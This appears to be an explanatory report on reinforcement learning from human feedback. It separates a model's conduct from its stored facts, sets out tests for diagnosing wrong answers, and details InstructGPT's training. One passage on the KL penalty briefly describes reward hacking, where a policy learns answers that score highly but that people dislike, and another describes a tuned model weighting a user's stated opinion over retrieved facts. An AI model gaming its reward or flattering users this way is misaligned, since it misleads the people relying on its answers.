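# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: shaping a language model's behaviour, not its store of facts

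## What pretraining gives a model and what feedback training changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known in late 2022 with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. RLHF comes late in training. The first and largest stage is pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus and gains most of its knowledge.

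### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token which really did come next in the training text gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

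$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the corpus, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a passage $x$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The sum can never exceed zero, and it climbs towards zero as the model puts more probability on the true continuation. The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or the wishes of a user.

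Pretraining stores facts in a model's parameters because they improve its predictions. If a passage breaks off at "the Parthenon, the temple of the goddess", grammar narrows the next word to a name, but the model needs a stored link between the Parthenon and Athena to favour the right one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue more generally in *The Persona Selection Model* that a strong predictor of varied text needs factual knowledge about the world, along with logic and common-sense physics.

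How this happens is easiest to see in a small model. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained one on biographies of made-up people, each giving a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home. They then tested it on new sentences about the same people, so memorising the training sentences word for word would not help. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. It then stopped improving for a while, doing no better than a predictor with no information about any individual. It began to link particular people to particular facts only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data included more people.

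A model learns patterns early in pretraining and individual facts later, after repetition. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from anything else in the text, so a model that has seen one only once, or never, has little basis for an answer. From this, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*: if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear there exactly once, a base model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Frequency does not fully determine what a model learns, though. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch of training and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer.

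### Why a base model does not do as it is asked

A base model has been pretrained but not tuned to act as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more French prompts instead of a story. One was for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time.

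This is a sensible prediction. On the web, a request for a short story may well appear in a list of writing exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly explains that base models sometimes answer a question with more questions because their training text contains lists of questions. GPT-3's three prompts also show that it could write French and had ideas about gods and time travel.

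OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning the same GPT-3 on people's demonstrations and comparisons. InstructGPT wrote the requested story in French, about a frog that travels to an ancient city in a time machine. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, so the model must have learned its French almost entirely in pretraining. Fine-tuning changed how it responded to a request in French.

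The example is only an illustration, since Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to make the point, although they did not pick among the outputs. They found that InstructGPT often replies in English to a request in another language, and that GPT-3 can do this kind of task with more careful prompting. One way is to lay the input out as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues cite a prompt of fourteen sample conversations that turns a base model into a rudimentary assistant. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so any ability it brings out was already there.

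### The stages of training

Developers usually describe four kinds of training, in this order:

1. Pretraining takes most of the computation and produces a base model, which may well continue the frog prompt with more prompts.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts with written answers to imitate. Someone writes a frog story, and the model learns to predict that story given the request; the formula is the one above, except that the sum runs over the tokens of the answer only.
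3. Preference training uses comparisons: someone reads two frog stories and marks the better one. Training then makes answers of the preferred sort more probable, either through a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to predict people's preferences, or directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO).
4. Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards puts an automatic test of correctness in the place of the human judge. A program can check a sum, or run a piece of code. It cannot tell whether the frog story is any good, but it can tell whether the story stays under 200 words.

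Training after pretraining is called post-training. Many developers now add a phase between the two called midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a shorter run on more specialised text, often including material already formatted as instructions and answers. A recent "base" model may therefore have seen many requests followed by replies, and could handle the frog request better than GPT-3 did.

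The order is a convention that some developers don't follow. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as SFT, then RL, then SFT again on the best outputs of the RL stage, then more RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, describes training the largest model with RL in five separate domains, with a verifier scoring the results, before a final round of SFT. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that ends with RLHF, which is used to improve open-ended answers that no objective test can score.

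The training stages also overlap in what they teach. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) applied RL with checkable rewards directly to a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 88.2 on IFEval, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions. A model that had already been through SFT and DPO scored 92.2 after the same RL training. Most of the ability to follow precise instructions can evidently be learned without any human comparisons.

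RLHF belongs to the third stage. Strictly, it means training the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to produce answers that score highly on a reward model built from human judgements. DPO has the same aim but uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, so it is preference training but not strictly RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023, and people still use the term for all post-training.

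When "RLHF" is used loosely to include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it is unclear which step produced an improvement. InstructGPT went through SFT and then RLHF, so comparing it with GPT-3 measures the combined effect. Lambert credits SFT with teaching the model to reply in a question-and-answer format, and RLHF with making the replies reliable, warm and engaging. On that account, SFT alone might have been enough to get GPT-3 to write a frog story, and RLHF would have made it a story that readers liked better. A claim that "RLHF" improved a model is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was compared with.

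### Conduct and parametric knowledge

The frog prompt separates two things that a user sees only in combination. Conduct is how a model responds given what it knows: whether it does the task, in what tone, whether it refuses, whether it admits doubt. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts stored in the model's parameters, as opposed to facts that someone supplies in the prompt. Writing a story instead of another exercise is conduct. That Athens had a temple to Athena is parametric knowledge, and a story can be obedient, charming and wrong about the temple. (Skills such as arithmetic or French grammar fit neither heading neatly. They come largely from pretraining, and RL with checkable rewards can sharpen some of them a good deal.)

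In an example from Lambert, a base model and a post-trained model both give the correct fact but continue differently. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

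*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also offers some evidence from inside a model. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions where the prompt asserted a wrong answer. Some of the model's internal components retrieve the answer, and others carry the opinion stated in the prompt. Post-training strengthened the components that carry the opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. In this model, tuning therefore changed behaviour, by giving a stated opinion more weight, but had little effect on how the model retrieved the fact. The study covers only one small model and one behaviour, and comparing the base and finished models cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible.

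The distinction between knowledge and behaviour blurs in two cases that matter in practice. One is admitting ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model lacked the knowledge, but giving a date anyway is behaviour, which training can change without teaching the model any birthdays. That behaviour still depends on knowledge, because the right response to each question depends on what the parameters store. Training that rewarded "I don't know" for every question would also suppress the birthdays the model has stored.

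The other is a fact that the model has stored but cannot always recall. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out how common this is. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually reproduce it when given the passage that precedes it in the Wikipedia article. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered.

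A fact that a model stores but fails to produce is still parametric knowledge, because the parameters hold it. The failure looks like ignorance from outside, but methods that change the model's behaviour may fix it. The share of facts missing from the parameters will be higher for a company's internal procedures, say, or last week's news than for Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in pretraining.

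### The claim to test

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, makes an early version of the claim. It suggests that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and so could teach little that was new. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that RLHF did not improve its exam results and lowered them unless the developers worked to prevent this.

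Preference training strongly changes a model's behaviour but adds few facts that appeared rarely or never in the pretraining text. Fixing behaviour and filling gaps in knowledge therefore require spending on different things.

OpenAI's two statements give reason to suspect that feedback training doesn't change a model's store of facts, but they don't measure this directly. Even 2% of the compute could insert some facts, and exams test reasoning as well as recall. Reinforcement learning's share of compute has also grown. By Lambert's figures, it took 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, and the share has kept growing since. Lambert expects that light post-training only draws out what is already in the model, but that the heaviest recipes do more. He also rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all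 of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining. This report's claim is narrower. It covers only preference training and facts, so a model that learns to reason far better through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't refute it.

Whether a failure comes from behaviour or missing knowledge determines which fix is worth paying for. GPT-3 failed at the frog story because of its behaviour, and a larger base model might also have written more exercises instead of the story. Ouyang and colleagues note that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. Demonstrations and comparisons were therefore the right things to pay for. If InstructGPT had instead placed the Parthenon in Sparta because it had not learned the correct location, paying people to choose between frog stories would have been a poor way to fix the error. The options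 would then be a larger model, more pretraining text on the subject, or a document about Athens in the prompt.

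## Telling a missing fact from a failure of conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Kimi-K2.5 for the capital of Poni Province. With its reasoning switched off, the model answered "Boulounga" instead of the correct answer, Gaoua.

The model may never have learned the capital, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. Other bad answers are failures of conduct, such as refusing a harmless question or ignoring a document the user supplied. The six tests below, run in order, can usually separate these causes.

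It helps to check first that the answer really is wrong. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined 100 answers that did not exactly match the expected text. Ten were paraphrases of the right answer, or gave it in more or less detail.

### Put the fact in the prompt

The easiest test is to state the fact and ask again: "Gaoua is the capital of Poni Province. What is the capital of Poni Province?" The model no longer has to recall anything, so if it still refuses or answers something else, the fault lies in its conduct, and a larger store of facts would not fix it. If the fact is given in a long document instead, the model may also fail because it reads long documents badly, so it helps to try the one-sentence version too.

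If the model now answers correctly, it can do the task once it has the fact. The fact may be missing from its parameters, or present but hard to recall, and the other five tests help show which.

### Ask the base model, with worked examples

A tuned model sometimes fails on a fact that its base model can produce. One way to check is to ask the base model the same question, again without supplying the answer. The base model may respond to a bare question by writing more questions, so it helps to put a few worked examples before it. Gekhman and colleagues used four question-and-answer pairs of the same kind. For a question about the capital of Poni Province, these would be four other provinces and their capitals.

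If the base model succeeds, the parameters held the fact before tuning, and post-training has probably made it harder to produce. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), for example, reports that after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. The open-ended score alone could make it look as if SFT had erased a large share of the model's facts.

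A wrong answer from the base model is weaker evidence, because a base model's answers depend heavily on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on MedConceptsQA, a set of four-option questions about medical codes. It scored 22.1%, worse than guessing, when they asked for the answer alone, and 40.4% when they told it to work through the structure of each code first.

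Developers of closed models seldom give access to the base version. Researchers can instead use Calderon and colleagues' storage test, since it needs only a prompt that stops just before the fact. Running their full set of tests on a leading model costs about $500.

### Sample many answers

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which gives the model's default answer. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated samples can produce answers other than the default. Gekhman and colleagues used both methods in SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a scheme they built to study fine-tuning on facts that a model lacks. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

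Each question goes into ten prompts, and each prompt has its own set of four worked examples. For every prompt the model gives one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, which makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. The number of right answers decides the category:

| Category | Rule | Example question (right answer) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
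| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The worked examples affect even the default answer. For Toledo District, in Belize, the model answered Punta Gorda with some prompts and Belmopan, the national capital, with others. For Benedict, its answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

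If a tuned model gets a HighlyKnown fact wrong, the error suggests a problem with its post-training or the wording of the prompt. Errors on MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts suggest a problem of recall. Unknown facts may well be missing from the model. Gekhman and colleagues checked this category by fine-tuning the model on other facts, and no version then answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. When they used fewer than ten prompts, they misclassified more facts that the model could answer as Unknown. They tested only one model.

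In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure. They count the correct answers among 128 samples and call this number accessibility. A fact that scores 100 is easy to bring out, while one that scores 5 can be brought out, but not reliably. They treat a score of 1 or 2 as hard to distinguish from noise.

A score of 0 does not prove that the fact is absent. Suppose the model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.5% per sample. The chance that all 128 samples miss it is

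$$(1-0.005)^{128}\approx 0.53$$

so the fact scores 0 about half the time. It would take about 600 samples to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%. Put the other way round, a score of 0 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any probability up to about 2.3%. Yang and colleagues also have direct evidence. When they trained three models with reinforcement learning on other facts, the models went on to answer 6–13% of the test questions that had scored 0, this time as their default answer. Some of those may be better guesses, but the training had not supplied the facts.

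Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday and picks dates at random has a 30% chance of being right at least once in 128 tries. The single right answer about Scott McGrew may also be luck, since "journalist" is a common occupation. In the SliCK data, only 5% of questions about which country a place is in were classed as Unknown, against 53% of questions about where a person was born, probably in part because there are far fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from. A rare correct answer is good evidence that the model knows the fact only when the question has many plausible answers.

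### Look for facts that the model never produces

Even a thousand samples can miss a stored fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, which another language model graded. If the expected answer was not among them, the researchers added it to the list of candidates.

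They then compared several ways of scoring the candidates. Some used only the model's visible output, such as the probability it gave to an answer, or the probability that it replied "True" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The alternative was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions. They measured each method on each question by

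$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

so $K=1$ means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. A simplified list of six candidates had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three of the eight pairs, so $K$ was 0.375. Ranking by the probe's scores put it first in all eight, although the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

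On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies between models. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

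These models evidently hold some facts that do not appear in their sampled answers. But recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and a probe may do well partly because the wrong candidates look implausible. The study also covers only small models, and a probe requires access to a model's internals.

A lighter test is to begin the model's reply for it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from starting the reply. But the right token also gives information about the answer. The cue "Ga", for example, rules out most towns in Burkina Faso. Sok and colleagues therefore do not take a correction as proof that the model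 stores the fact. They give more weight to their finding that the models could also solve most of the corrected questions by reasoning, without a cue.

### Ask for related facts first

Zhang and colleagues tried the Poni Province question again with two other prompts. The first asked for an answer and an explanation, and Kimi-K2.5 answered "Kedougou" and added some invented detail about the province. The second told it to identify the kind of fact needed, recall the relevant facts and only then answer. This time the model wrote that Poni is a province of Burkina Faso and that its capital is Gaoua. The question was not multiple choice, so a lucky guess is unlikely, and the model had almost certainly stored the fact.

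Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why this works, using models that can run with reasoning on or off. Extra computation is part of the explanation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The related facts that a model recalls while reasoning contribute more. They took a short list of these facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is right.

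If the model succeeds only after such a prompt, the likely cause of its earlier failure is poor recall. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking first let models built for reasoning answer correctly on 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts the models had not stored, the figure was only 5–20%, perhaps because they inferred the answers from other facts. A failure even after the prompt is less informative, since models still can't recall many stored facts. The facts in the model's reasoning also need checking, because reasoning that contains invented facts is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

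### Try a larger model of the same family

If every test so far has failed to bring out the fact but a larger model from the same family answers correctly, the smaller model probably never stored it. Calderon and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. If the largest model fails too, the pretraining text probably contained the fact rarely or not at all. This reasoning assumes that the models learned from much the same text, which is worth confirming in the developer's documentation.

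The order of the tests matters because a larger model's success is weak evidence on its own. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 21.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Those scores don't separate the effect of storing more facts from the effect of recalling them better. Large models can also still have poor recall. The first-token cue corrected 40–50% of errors in 13 of the 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

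### A worked case: the wrong procedure code

Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 what procedure code 57.95 means in ICD-9, a system of codes for diagnoses and hospital procedures. The options were relieving pressure in the eye, replacing a urinary catheter, fusing a joint and taking a heart biopsy. The correct answer was the catheter replacement, but V3 chose the eye procedure. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, V3 made the same choice and supported it with a confident passage about glaucoma.

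V3 chose one of the options, as instructed, so its error was not a failure to follow instructions. A structured prompt then told it to recall the code's general category and how the code breaks down, consider each option, and then choose. This time V3 wrote that category 57 covers bladder operations and that 57.95 is catheter replacement, and it chose correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, worked through the category in the same way without being told to.

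One corrected answer proves little when a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The results for the whole of MedConceptsQA are much stronger evidence:

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 |
| Answer with explanation | 63.2% | 79.0% | 15.8 |
| Structured recall | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

The gap closed because V3 improved by 17.6 points, while R1 hardly changed. The prompt contained no medical facts, so V3 must have drawn on what it had already stored. Kimi-K2.5's results show that the improvement was more than random variation between runs. With reasoning off, the model got 29% of the questions wrong in all three runs when it gave only an answer, and 6% when it used structured recall.

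It is still unclear exactly what V3 had stored. Only one of the four options concerned the bladder, so knowing what category 57 covers was enough to answer. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 94 questions about patent codes, with wrong options taken from neighbouring codes. V3's score on that set rose from 41.5% to 55.3% with structured recall, and to 59.6% with a plain request for an explanation. So V3 also holds some fine detail, although the structured prompt did no better there than the simpler one.

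V3's error on code 57.95 is best classed as a failure of recall. V3 had stored the category and probably the code itself, and a question without answer options would test this. A structured prompt or a reasoning model is therefore worth trying before paying to add medical facts. Neither is accurate enough for a hospital's billing office, because V3 still got 28% of four-option questions wrong with the structured prompt, and the reasoning model R1 got 21% wrong. The office should put the official code list in the prompt.

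### From symptom to remedy

Any one question can mislead, so it is better to run the tests on a batch of failures and treat the commonest cause first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is still bad with the fact in the prompt | Conduct | Clearer instructions, then demonstrations or preference training |
| The base model is right and the tuned model wrong | Post-training made the fact harder to produce | Change the tuning data or go back to an earlier version |
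| Some samples are right, or the answer comes after related facts | Poor recall | Prompt for related facts, use a reasoning model, or train recall with reinforcement learning |
| No test brings out the fact, but a larger model in the family has it | The smaller model did not store it | Supply the fact in the prompt, or use the larger model if many such facts matter |
| No model in the family has the fact | The pretraining text had it rarely or never | Supply documents, or train further on text that contains it |
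| The model gives a different confident answer each time, and no test brings out the fact | A missing fact, plus a habit of guessing | Supply the fact, and train the model to admit doubt |

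## Training a model to carry out users' tasks

If a model answers badly even with the necessary fact in its prompt, and clearer instructions don't help, the next step is to train its behaviour. InstructGPT is a good example because OpenAI published its data sizes, formulas and labelling instructions. Developers have since replaced many parts of this 2022 method, but their current methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

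### Demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. Applicants first took a test that measured how well they spotted sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered delicate requests.

These labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because people seldom gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to imitate the labellers' answers.

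Ouyang and colleagues trained the model for 16 passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop training, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT model by how highly a reward model scored its answers.

### Comparisons and the reward model

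Labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}=K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

The reward model is a language model with a new last layer, so that it gives one number for a prompt and an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout, because larger ones were less stable in training. They trained it to minimise

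$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the answer that the labeller ranked lower.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
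- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference between two scores into a probability.
- The fraction in front stops prompts with long rankings from counting for more than the others.

The formula relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores.

Suppose the reward model gives frog story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4, and the labeller preferred A. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)\approx0.69$, so the predicted probability of this choice is about 0.69. The loss for the pair is $-\log 0.69\approx0.37$. If the labeller had preferred B, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

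Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the labeller's choice relative to the other score. The strength of this push is one minus the probability assigned to that choice, so it is 0.31 if the scores were already in the right order and 0.69 if they were not. Once the gap in favour of A reaches 2, the loss falls to 0.13 and the pair has little further effect.

The loss depends only on which story the labeller preferred. The labeller may have liked A for its humour, its length or its accuracy about Greece, and the reward model can learn the reason only from patterns across thousands of choices. The choices are also noisy. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. In a test with separate groups of labellers, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on,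 and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last step used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgements. The policy, which starts as the SFT model, answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. Another model, the value function, predicts the expected score. PPO also limits how much any one batch can change the policy. InstructGPT's policy wrote about 256,000 answers during this step, roughly eight per prompt.

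Training maximises the following objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The same probability under the SFT model, which stays fixed, is $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. The first average is over customer prompts and the policy's own answers to them ($D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}$). The second is over pretraining text ($D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$), where $x$ is a passage instead of a prompt. The coefficients $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$ weight the two terms that follow the reward.

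The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 1.65 times as probable as under the SFT model. The logarithm of the ratio of the whole answer's probabilities is then about 50, and the penalty is $0.02\times50=1$ point of reward. The change increases the total reward only if it raises the answer's score by more than 1 point.

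The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers that earlier models wrote, so its scores for very different answers may be wrong. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to give answers that score highly but that people dislike, which is known as reward hacking. The term with $\gamma$ continues ordinary pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning, which limits the loss of other abilities.

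### What changed in InstructGPT's behaviour

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175B InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. Adding text before GPT-3's prompts can close part of this gap without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to add. With the winning text, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

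InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with a 175B model that had only been through SFT. Both models had learned from demonstrations, so this figure isolates the effect of preference training. Labellers who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so the preference did not depend on prompts that suited InstructGPT.

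Labellers also recorded specific faults. InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful answers. On tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising an article or answering questions about it, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

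This last gain shows that InstructGPT kept to a supplied text better. A summary needs no facts beyond those in the article, so a model can stop inventing details without learning anything new about the world. The gain is therefore not evidence that InstructGPT would answer more questions correctly with no text to rely on.

The training carried over to kinds of request that were rare in the data. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer, while InstructGPT explained that the list held binomial coefficients, which is nearly right. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts, so it already had much of the necessary ability. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often the training carries over in this way.

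The source of the prompts also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A team that wants to improve a product should therefore train on requests from its own users.

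### What InstructGPT still got wrong

InstructGPT accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its answer was that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, and listed the unknown factors before the likely outcomes. It also did worse on requests that combined several constraints, such as one for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

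Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own labelling instructions caused the hedging. They had told labellers to reward humility about what is known, so labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly. They attribute the model's trouble with false premises to the training data, which had few prompts containing one. For both faults, they suggest collecting prompts designed to trigger the bad behaviour.

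The labellers' priorities may have contributed too. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. Under the evaluation instructions, a good answer to a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail rejects the premise. A labeller who puts helpfulness first could easily prefer an answer that accepts it. When a trained model has an odd habit, the labelling instructions and a sample of the comparisons are good places to look for the cause.

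### Demonstrations alone, or comparisons as well?

Demonstrations alone are often enough to teach a format or a fixed style, and they need no judge or reward model. But someone has to write good answers, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

Comparisons also contain information that is lost when a model learns only to imitate the preferred answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on only the preferred summary from each pair, and it did little better than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Methods that also used the rejected summary did much better.

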